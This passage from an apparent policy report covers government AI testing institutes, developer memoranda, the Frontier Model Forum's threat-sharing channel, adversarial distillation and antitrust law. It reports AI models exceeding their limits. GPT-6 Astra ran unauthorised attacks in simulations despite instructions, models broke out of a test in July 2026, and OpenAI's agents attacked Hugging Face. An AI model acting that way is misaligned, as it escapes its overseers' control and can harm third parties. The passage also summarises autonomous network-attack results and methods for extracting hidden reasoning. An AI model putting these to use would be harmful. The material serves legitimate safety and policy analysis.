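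A permanent legal basis would not by itself give CAISI more power over developers. The 2024 bills would have left testing voluntary. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. Under their bill, a developer that deployed an advanced system without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

As a compromise between these two approaches, Congress could establish CAISI in law, give its director a fixed term and require developers to send it a short notice before releasing a model that their own tests suggest may be dangerous. CAISI would then at least know which models to ask about. Developers could still negotiate deeper access through agreements, which would preserve most of the benefits of voluntary cooperation.

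Giving CAISI the power to delay releases would be riskier. Officials would need a threshold clear enough to apply under time pressure, and METR's experience with Anthropic's automated-research threshold shows how hard that can be. They would also need protection from political interference. After what happened to Burns, a future director might face pressure to delay releases by a developer that the White House dislikes or to spare that developer's competitors.

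## Working with the UK AI Security Institute and other national institutes

Developers can also give UK AISI access to unreleased models, and it publishes more of its findings than CAISI does. The British government has published its memoranda with three developers. In them, the companies agree to share much less than UK AISI seems to get in practice.

### The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

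The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) made all three agreements. They mostly cover economic matters such as AI in public services, data centres and scientific research, but each has a short passage on security.

Dario Amodei signed Anthropic's memorandum with the UK government on February 13, 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) says the company and UK AISI "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. It does not mention access to models. The only information Anthropic specifically offers the government in it is data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models.

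OpenAI's memorandum with the UK followed in July, signed by Sam Altman, according to OpenAI (2025). In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. It may also include deepening knowledge of the models "across government", so OpenAI should expect some of what it shares to reach other departments.

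Google DeepMind made the firmest promise. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) commits the company to giving UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text does not specify whether "priority" means access before the public, before other institutes or before ordinary customers. The company will also exchange information on new security risks, economic effects and signs that AI progress is speeding up.

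| Developer | Date | What the company will share | Key wording | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed February 13, 2025 | Research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks; data on how people use its models | "will continue" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Published July 21, 2025 | Possibly a technical information sharing programme | "may include" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Published December 11, 2025 | Priority access to models; information on capabilities, risks and economic effects | "will deepen" | 36 months |

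All three texts say they are voluntary and not legally binding. They do not affect any binding agreements, so a company may have a separate contract, for example on confidentiality. None sets a number of days for testing, requires access before release or gives UK AISI a right to publish.

Google DeepMind also has a research memorandum with UK AISI itself. The memorandum provides for shared access to data and joint publications, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. An early project is about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI in May 2026, on the same day as its agreement with CAISI.

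In practice, the collaboration goes beyond what the memoranda set out. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the memorandum. A repost of OpenAI's account, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes roughly weekly meetings, custom versions of the system and testing resources that OpenAI does not make public. With this support, the testers found failures that would have been harder for an outside attacker to reproduce. A memorandum like these would leave almost all the practical terms open, so a developer starting to work with UK AISI should settle them in a separate document.

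### What UK AISI learned about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and UK AISI published its test results later that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. UK AISI first tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

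Each challenge tests a narrow skill, but a real attacker has to combine many skills, so UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack, gave it initial access to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

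UK AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May, it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this checkpoint had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

The rise from three successes to six is, on its own, weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would get at least six of the nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this makes a real improvement more likely. If a developer gives an institute only an early checkpoint, a reassuring result may therefore no longer hold at launch.

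Neither simulation had active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

UK AISI describes its first round as pre-deployment testing, but neither post gives the date when Anthropic or British ministers received the results. The public got them after Anthropic's announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, so it was still useful for readers to have scores from a tester that was not selling the model.

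### The tests of Astra

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. In September 2026 the institute reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the findings.

On December 1 the institute published results from "Zero Energy", a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its design. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

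Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports about five hours and $50, presumably for one of the fastest runs. UK AISI had disabled some of the test network's usual protections, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than the testers intended.

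The order in which people learned of these results is clearer than it was for Mythos Preview. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model. According to TRT Haber, the Prime Minister received the findings before a speech on AI, which took place the day before publication. The public saw the results about two weeks after the model went on the market.

When UK AISI published its findings, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) lists the NCSC's advice, which included fixing vulnerabilities within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can properly monitor. This is close to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted a government coordinator to do for defenders. The advice would have been more useful before the launch, although the public version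 of the model had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

### How institutes share with one another

The American and British institutes have the closest partnership. In April 2024 they signed a memorandum to develop tests together, share information and exchange staff (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*). They would also "share model access", according to UK AISI's summary. Besides OpenAI's o1, they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that autumn.

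Their joint work continued after both institutes changed their names. On July 23, 2026, they published an evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Because both governments used the same test, neither had to check whether their scores were comparable. The model was already public, so the institutes could publish within days without revealing anything about an unreleased product.

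A wider group meets through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

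The network's members mostly share methods. Britain, Japan and Singapore led a joint exercise with other members, published in July 2025, on how to test AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim as building better, shared tests. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as how to choose benchmarks and draw out a model's full abilities.

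Members also have to decide what to keep from one another and the public. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data about weapons or hacking and details of jailbreaks. The proposal resembles the Frontier Model Forum's tiers and would let institutes compare methods without sharing a company's most sensitive results.

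National interests limit the cooperation too. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI, 2026). Britain has also made separate arrangements with individual countries. Its May 2026 memorandum with Australia covers information on emerging capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain issued a joint statement with Germany the following month.

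### What a developer's consent covers

None of the three British memoranda mentions passing a company's information to another government. CAISI's agreements may mention it, but their full text is not public. The institutes' own 2024 memorandum does not show whether developers have agreed to such sharing, because two governments can agree to share access to models without the developers' consent.

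This was probably not a problem for the 2024 joint tests, since Anthropic and OpenAI were dealing with both institutes and could give each access directly. It would matter more if UK AISI tested a model alone and then wanted to send the results to Australia.

According to the public texts, a company that gives UK AISI a model has agreed to testing in Britain. OpenAI has also accepted that knowledge may spread within the British government. Neither of these clearly permits sending results abroad, though an unpublished contract might.

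A company may care a great deal about who receives its information. The European Union belongs to the international network, and the European Commission can fine developers. A company might be happy to discuss an awkward result with British researchers but want its lawyers involved before it reached the Commission.

A developer can deal with most of this by writing three rules into its access agreement:

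- The institute may share its methods and general lessons with any partner.
- It may share results on an unreleased model only with institutes the agreement names.
- It must ask each time before passing on model weights, internal documents or working jailbreaks.

The agreement should also let the institute warn an allied government immediately about an imminent threat, provided it tells the developer at the same time. Without this provision, a slow reply from the developer could delay the warning.

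### British and American practice compared

UK AISI and CAISI have similar legal positions but differ in how much they make public.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary; no statutory power to demand access | Voluntary; no statutory power to demand access |
| Agreements | Three DSIT memoranda published | Announced, but full texts unpublished |
| Access | Unreleased models, including some with safeguards off; companies' internal monitors | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or off; tests in classified settings |
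| Publication | Detailed results on named American models, usually after release | Most results unpublished; detailed reports on several Chinese models |

It is hard to tell whether UK AISI or CAISI gets deeper access, because outsiders cannot judge the depth of CAISI's classified tests. UK AISI has attacked the monitoring systems that companies use to watch their AI agents and has studied an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment.

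CAISI and UK AISI differ more clearly in what they publish. CAISI has published detailed scores for Chinese models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, whose developers have no agreement with CAISI that they could withdraw from. UK AISI publishes similar detail about the American companies it depends on.

Because UK AISI depends on companies for access, a company that dislikes a report can give it less access next time. The institute therefore has a reason to soften its findings or keep them private. The public might not notice, because if the institute never mentions a test, its list of publications won't show that anything is missing.

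High hacking scores are poor evidence against this, since a company may be pleased when a government confirms that its model is powerful. The September findings on Astra are better evidence, because they concerned a model that broke rules. OpenAI nevertheless let UK AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release that November. The institute has also published an account of an embarrassing incident of its own, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI went beyond the limits of a test in July 2026. OpenAI says the institute told it about the incident on August 3, before publishing.

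The British government does not seem to have answered the criticism directly. It explains in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that it publishes UK AISI's evidence to strengthen transparency and build trust, but that does not protect the institute from a company that objects. UK AISI could reassure outsiders by listing every model it has tested, with the dates, once the model is public. Readers would then at least know which results were missing.

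## Sharing threats and vulnerabilities among developers through the Frontier Model Forum

A government institute that finds a way past one developer's safeguards tells that developer. The same method may work on a competitor's model, but the competitor might never hear of it unless the first developer passes it on. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs a private channel for sharing such findings, under the agreement its members signed in March 2025.

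### What the members share

All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed the agreement. Meserole (2026), the FMF's executive director, calls it a voluntary "side agreement" in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. The phrase suggests that its terms are separate from those of membership. If so, another company could perhaps sign it without joining the FMF.

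Information must fit one of three categories. The FMF gives only general examples, so the specific ones in the last column are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that compromises a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data | A prompt that gets several companies' models to answer questions they should refuse |
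| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work | The network addresses a criminal group uses to open fake accounts |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously | A finding that one extra software tool makes a model much better at planning cyberattacks |

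Because sharing is voluntary, members can hold findings back, and they probably have the most reason to do so with capabilities of concern. A company can warn others about a jailbreak by passing on only the prompt, but warning them about a capability may require it to reveal how good its unreleased model is.

### How a warning reaches another company

The FMF has written protocols for sharing each kind of information but has not published them, so outsiders know only the rough outline. When a member's testers discover a jailbreak, the company decides whether to share it and in how much detail, considering the FMF's reporting tiers if the finding concerns biology. If it shares the jailbreak, it sends the information through the FMF's confidential system, and staff working on the same problem at other companies can try the jailbreak on their own models.

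The Frontier Model Forum practised sharing information with material that its members had already made public. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models. The Forum helped notify researchers working on these problems at other firms. This was an easy test, since members didn't have to share secrets with competitors.

The agreement limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, which fall into four groups.

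| Purpose | Permitted uses | What a recipient could do with a shared jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Making models safer | Safe development of models; safeguards; safety research | Write similar prompts and train its model to refuse them |
| Looking for weaknesses | Model evaluations; vulnerability assessments of its own systems | Try the jailbreak on its next model before release |
| Catching and handling attacks | Threat detection and security; monitoring and detection systems; incident response | Look for accounts that are using the prompt |
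| Setting internal rules | Safety guidance development | Change its policy on which products need extra monitoring |

A recipient may not use the information to improve its products in general, but the distinction between general improvement and permitted safety work is unclear. For instance, the agreement lets a company create artificial training examples to fix a known safety gap. If those examples also teach the model to stop refusing harmless questions, customers will like the product better. The FMF has not published how it checks what members do with shared information or what happens to a member that misuses it.

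### Why the scope is narrow

The FMF thinks that a sharing scheme with a vague purpose can fail. Companies may send so much unimportant information that recipients stop paying attention, or no one may act on an important warning because nobody is responsible for receiving it. With only three categories, the FMF can connect the teams that build defences against those risks. More general security channels already exist for other matters. A narrow scope also makes it easier to design the exchange to comply with antitrust law.

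These are good reasons, but the agreement leaves out some problems that developers might usefully discuss. For example, a chatbot that flatters users or encourages a delusion can do harm, but this behaviour does not clearly fit any of the categories.

An AI agent's escape from a test would probably fall under the FMF's capabilities of concern, since "model autonomy" is one of its examples. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of further breakouts. They often did so weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A private channel could save the most time in such cases, because a company could warn other FMF members well before it was ready to publish.

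It is not publicly known whether any company did. In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, the Frontier Model Forum's publications page listed nothing about information sharing newer than its May brief and Meserole's June testimony.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had supported their efforts to make their models safer and more secure. By May it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not describe any of them.

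The FMF also used the exchange to produce shared resources on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate user or an attacker. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be bioterrorist might both ask how a virus evades the immune system. The resources include guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing whether they do. In February the FMF hoped to reveal more about them later in the year, but as of September, no title on its publications page clearly matched them. It may be keeping some of them private, since it also plans to distribute tools too sensitive to release publicly.

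The FMF has not published the text of the agreement, the number of warnings members have exchanged or how quickly recipients acted on them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members exchange several warnings a week or a few a year, or whether one company provides most of them. It is also unclear how much members have shared about capabilities. The FMF says they have shared every kind of information the agreement covers, but its examples are vulnerabilities, jailbreaks and protocols.

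By comparison, OpenAI published how often the attack succeeded and how long it took to fix the flaws that CAISI found in its agent. The FMF could publish similar figures without naming companies. Even a yearly count of warnings in each category, along with the typical time recipients took to fix the problem, would show whether the channel is useful.

### The dispute over adversarial distillation

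The best-documented and most contested use of the channel is sharing information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on another company's model outputs at scale, against that company's terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on April 6 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing this information through the FMF.

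OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, according to the longer version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Neither version names Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as participants.

The companies want to detect distillation, identify who is responsible and stop them. They have not disclosed exactly what they share. Cybersecurity firms regularly share data on attacks and attackers' tactics, so the AI companies probably exchange details of suspicious accounts and patterns of requests.

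A company working alone may struggle to spot distillation because the individual requests can look innocent. Developers usually hide a reasoning model's full chain of thought, the most valuable material for a copier. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from February 2026, describes several ways of getting at it:

- The copier asks the model to show its reasoning on difficult science problems, and collects the answers.
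- It submits a draft chain of reasoning and asks the model to criticise and improve it.
- It has the model grade another model's answers and explain its marking in detail.

Students and researchers make the same kinds of request as someone trying to copy a model, so the scale of a copying operation may only become clear when someone looks at many accounts together. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Anthropic disclosed in February that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had 16 million interactions with Claude. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. If a copier also spreads its requests over three companies, each company sees only part of the operation.

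Meserole gives two safety reasons for stopping this copying. A foreign government could use the copied abilities to attack the United States. And if the copier releases its model openly, anyone can use those abilities without the original developer's safeguards. The copier could add its own safeguards, but people who download an open-weight model can often remove them.

Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 and found some hacking ability, so the worry about openly available hacking skills is realistic. The tests do not show how much of that ability came from distillation.

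The companies also have a lot of money at stake. According to an anonymous source in the Bloomberg story, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the cooperation as protecting the companies' "commercial edge" against cheaper Chinese rivals. OpenAI complained to Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, which is mainly a commercial objection.

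It is hard to establish how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. As of April, the three American companies had not published evidence on this. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) later examined Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that distillation had become essential to the rise of Chinese models. But developers also distil their own models and openly licensed ones, so this finding does not show how much of the distillation broke another company's terms.

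LawAI, a research organisation, questions whether distillation is theft. If it is closer to a breach of contract, competitors would need a justification other than theft for acting together against a customer.

The companies probably have both safety and commercial motives. The FMF's rules offer a way to separate them, because members can use shared information only for safety and security. Blocking accounts that collect answers about hacking or dangerous biology clearly fits that purpose. Blocking accounts that copy only a model's skill at writing advertisements would mainly protect revenue. Many cases will fall in between, because general reasoning is useful for both dangerous and commercial tasks. The companies could strengthen their safety argument by publishing rough figures on which abilities the accounts were trying to copy.

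This cooperation has been limited so far, partly because the companies are unsure what antitrust law lets them share. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that industry defences are necessary but not sufficient, and that the government should step in. The White House warned in an April memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the same month.

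### Developers outside the FMF

Several important developers do not belong to the FMF, including xAI, France's Mistral and all the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave each of the five non-members it rated a D or D- for information sharing, although Meta, a member, got only a D+.

This gap weakens the protection members get. If all members block a jailbreak that also works on xAI's Grok, an attacker can switch to Grok. A non-member may also discover an attack first and have no established way to warn the others.

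The FMF has not announced any participants or results for its planned trial with non-members, so outsiders do not know whether the trial has begun. Companies that want to take part can ask the FMF.

The accusations about distillation make expansion harder. Members could hardly send DeepSeek the patterns they use to detect it, but they could still warn Chinese developers about a jailbreak that helps people make weapons, since everyone is safer if those developers' models also refuse to help. The FMF would then need to decide who receives each piece of information instead of sharing everything with every participant.

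Governments also don't receive the information that members share through the FMF, which is still considering what it might share with them. Individual members can brief CAISI or UK AISI, but each can describe only its own experience. An official who wants to know whether five developers have seen the same attack must ask all five, even though the FMF might already know.

### The proposed government centre

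The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader channel, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI security (AI-ISAC). Companies in many industries already use such centres to warn one another about cyberattacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director were to set up the AI-ISAC. One of its purposes would be to help companies deal with distillation.

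Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The administration does not seem to have announced its opening since.

CISA's position has also become less certain. It spoke for the project in February, but in November Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency was missing from the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. On November 12 the group discussed national standards for developers to report incidents and share cybersecurity information. It might revive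 the AI-ISAC or propose something else in its recommendations, due in early 2027.

Some existing organisations doubt that the country needs a new centre. IT-ISAC, the IT industry's own centre, responded to the Action Plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole similarly told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. He began his testimony by promising not to advocate specific policies, but this advice favours the FMF, which already runs an information-sharing channel.

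They are probably right about speed, since the government has made little progress in more than a year. But the existing channels are poorly connected. A hospital's security team can get warnings from the healthcare industry's ISAC, which is not a member of the FMF. If an FMF member learned that criminals were using a jailbroken model against hospitals, the FMF would need an agreed way to warn the hospitals. Arranging this with each ISAC would be easier than founding a new centre and would provide much of the benefit.

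The government has opened one related channel, for flaws in ordinary software, many of which AI models now discover. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the channel, Gold Eagle, launched on July 14, 2026, under the president's June order. AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators use it to coordinate repairs. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates, then discloses flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University.

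A developer therefore has to work out whether a flaw is in its model or in other software. If its model finds a bug in a hospital's database software, the developer should report the bug to Gold Eagle. If someone tricks the model into exploiting that bug, the developer should report the trick to the FMF. A serious case may call for both reports, because fixing the database software does not stop the trick from working elsewhere.

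### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Competitors can also learn about weaknesses by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 with publicly available models, and both published their results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked for behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. The tests therefore covered some behaviour that the FMF's agreement leaves out.

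ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than conversational ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were among the more resistant models, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable. This is useful to other developers because it suggests that a safeguard that works on a company's reasoning model may not protect its cheaper chatbot.

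A competitor makes a good tester in some ways, because its staff know how to draw out a model's abilities and have their own tests, which may reveal problems that the developer's tests miss. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wants AI developers to do more of this testing because AI has reached a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

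A company testing a competitor's models might exaggerate their flaws, or go easy on them because the competitor will soon be testing its models. Publishing both sets of results helps, because each company can object to unfair claims. Access also depends on goodwill between companies that often clash. SQ Magazine notes that Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI broke its terms of service.

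The exercise could not have delayed a dangerous release, because the companies tested models that were already on the market. The tests took place before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1. Testing an unreleased model would be more useful for safety, but few companies would want to show a competitor their next product. An independent evaluator could act as a go-between, as it could for private test questions.

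### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body to set common rules for this kind of testing. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly proposed a US-backed standards body in July 2026. The three companies had held several working-group meetings by mid-September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

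Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which could help companies that signed the Joint Commitment in September and now need an auditor.

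ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it. They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself.

The authority does not seem to have launched yet. If it launches, it would write standards and decide who is qualified to check that companies meet them, whereas the FMF passes information between companies and publishes advice.

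The three AI companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. Unlike the new plan, FINRA is backed by federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. Without a law requiring membership, a company could refuse to join the new authority or leave after an unfavourable audit.

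Meta may well refuse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products. Meta belongs to the FMF, so it is apparently willing to exchange warnings with competitors but not to let them help set its rules.

### Can the industry govern itself?

Many critics think industry bodies like the FMF are too weak. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation "not enough for AI" in September, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it too. The companies fund these bodies and choose their leaders, and they can lose money if a standard delays a product. The companies also decide what the public learns, which may be little, as the FMF's vague account of its first year shows.

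OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports federal safety requirements but argues that the leading developers must create a standards body even if the government does not back it. People in the industry say that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine the most complex systems properly.

This is a good argument for starting now. An imperfect testing standard is better than none, and three companies can agree on one faster than Congress can pass a law. But that is not a reason for outsiders to trust the results in the meantime. The companies could help build that trust by giving people from outside the industry a majority on the authority's board and publishing every audit conclusion, including the bad ones.

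Other critics fear that these bodies will keep competitors out. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece about the Joint Commitment, argues that large companies are promoting rules they already follow. If Congress turns those rules into law, smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to pay for audits and safety teams that the large companies already have. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors.

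The objection is serious for the planned authority, because an expensive audit costs a small developer a much larger share of its revenue. It applies less to exchanging warnings, since a small developer can receive details of a jailbreak at little cost and may need the help more than Google does. But that is true only if small developers can get the warnings. The FMF could start by publishing how a non-member can apply to its pilot and what it would have to share in return.

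## Keeping shared information confidential and lawful

Before a developer warns a competitor about a jailbreak or gives CAISI a test result, its lawyers have to decide whether the law allows it, who else could obtain the information and whether anyone could use it against the company. American law is fairly clear on these questions for ordinary hacking data, such as the network addresses an attacker uses, but much less clear for a finding that a model has become dangerous.

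### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

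Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a mere exchange of information, but an exchange can be evidence of a secret agreement. Suppose two developers tell each other when they will release their next models, and both then delay by three months. A court might infer that they agreed to delay. Even without an agreement, a company that knows its competitor's model is months away has less reason to hurry or cut prices.

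In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly stated that properly designed sharing of technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement covers material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, but not prices, costs, customers, output or strategic plans. A jailbreak prompt reveals none of this commercial information, and Mondaq finds that warnings about model vulnerabilities and misuse can resemble the technical data the statement covers. Discussions of capabilities, release timing or investment in training are more likely to raise antitrust concerns. This is awkward for the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), whose agreement covers "capabilities of concern".

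An agreement to slow down carries the most risk, because a court could treat it as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification would save an agreement if the court decided its only purpose was to restrict production. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

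In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. A senior Commission official stressed in March that exchanging information can be enough, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). He was discussing software that sets prices, but Article 101 applies to AI developers too, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission does not seem to have said how it would treat safety warnings between developers, but a company with a new kind of question can ask it for informal guidance.

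The usual safeguard is to keep safety work separate from commercial decisions. Mondaq advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making their own decisions. In practice, this means security engineers join calls instead of product managers, a lawyer approves each agenda, and each company decides alone how to respond to a warning.

Companies that do safety research together can also register the project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts judge genuine joint research under the rule of reason, and registration limits a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for an agreement to slow down AI development.

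A company can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched these letters on July 8. Four weeks later, it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote their shares. A letter is useful, but the department can withdraw it, and having one does not stop a customer from suing.

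### Does safety coordination need a waiver?

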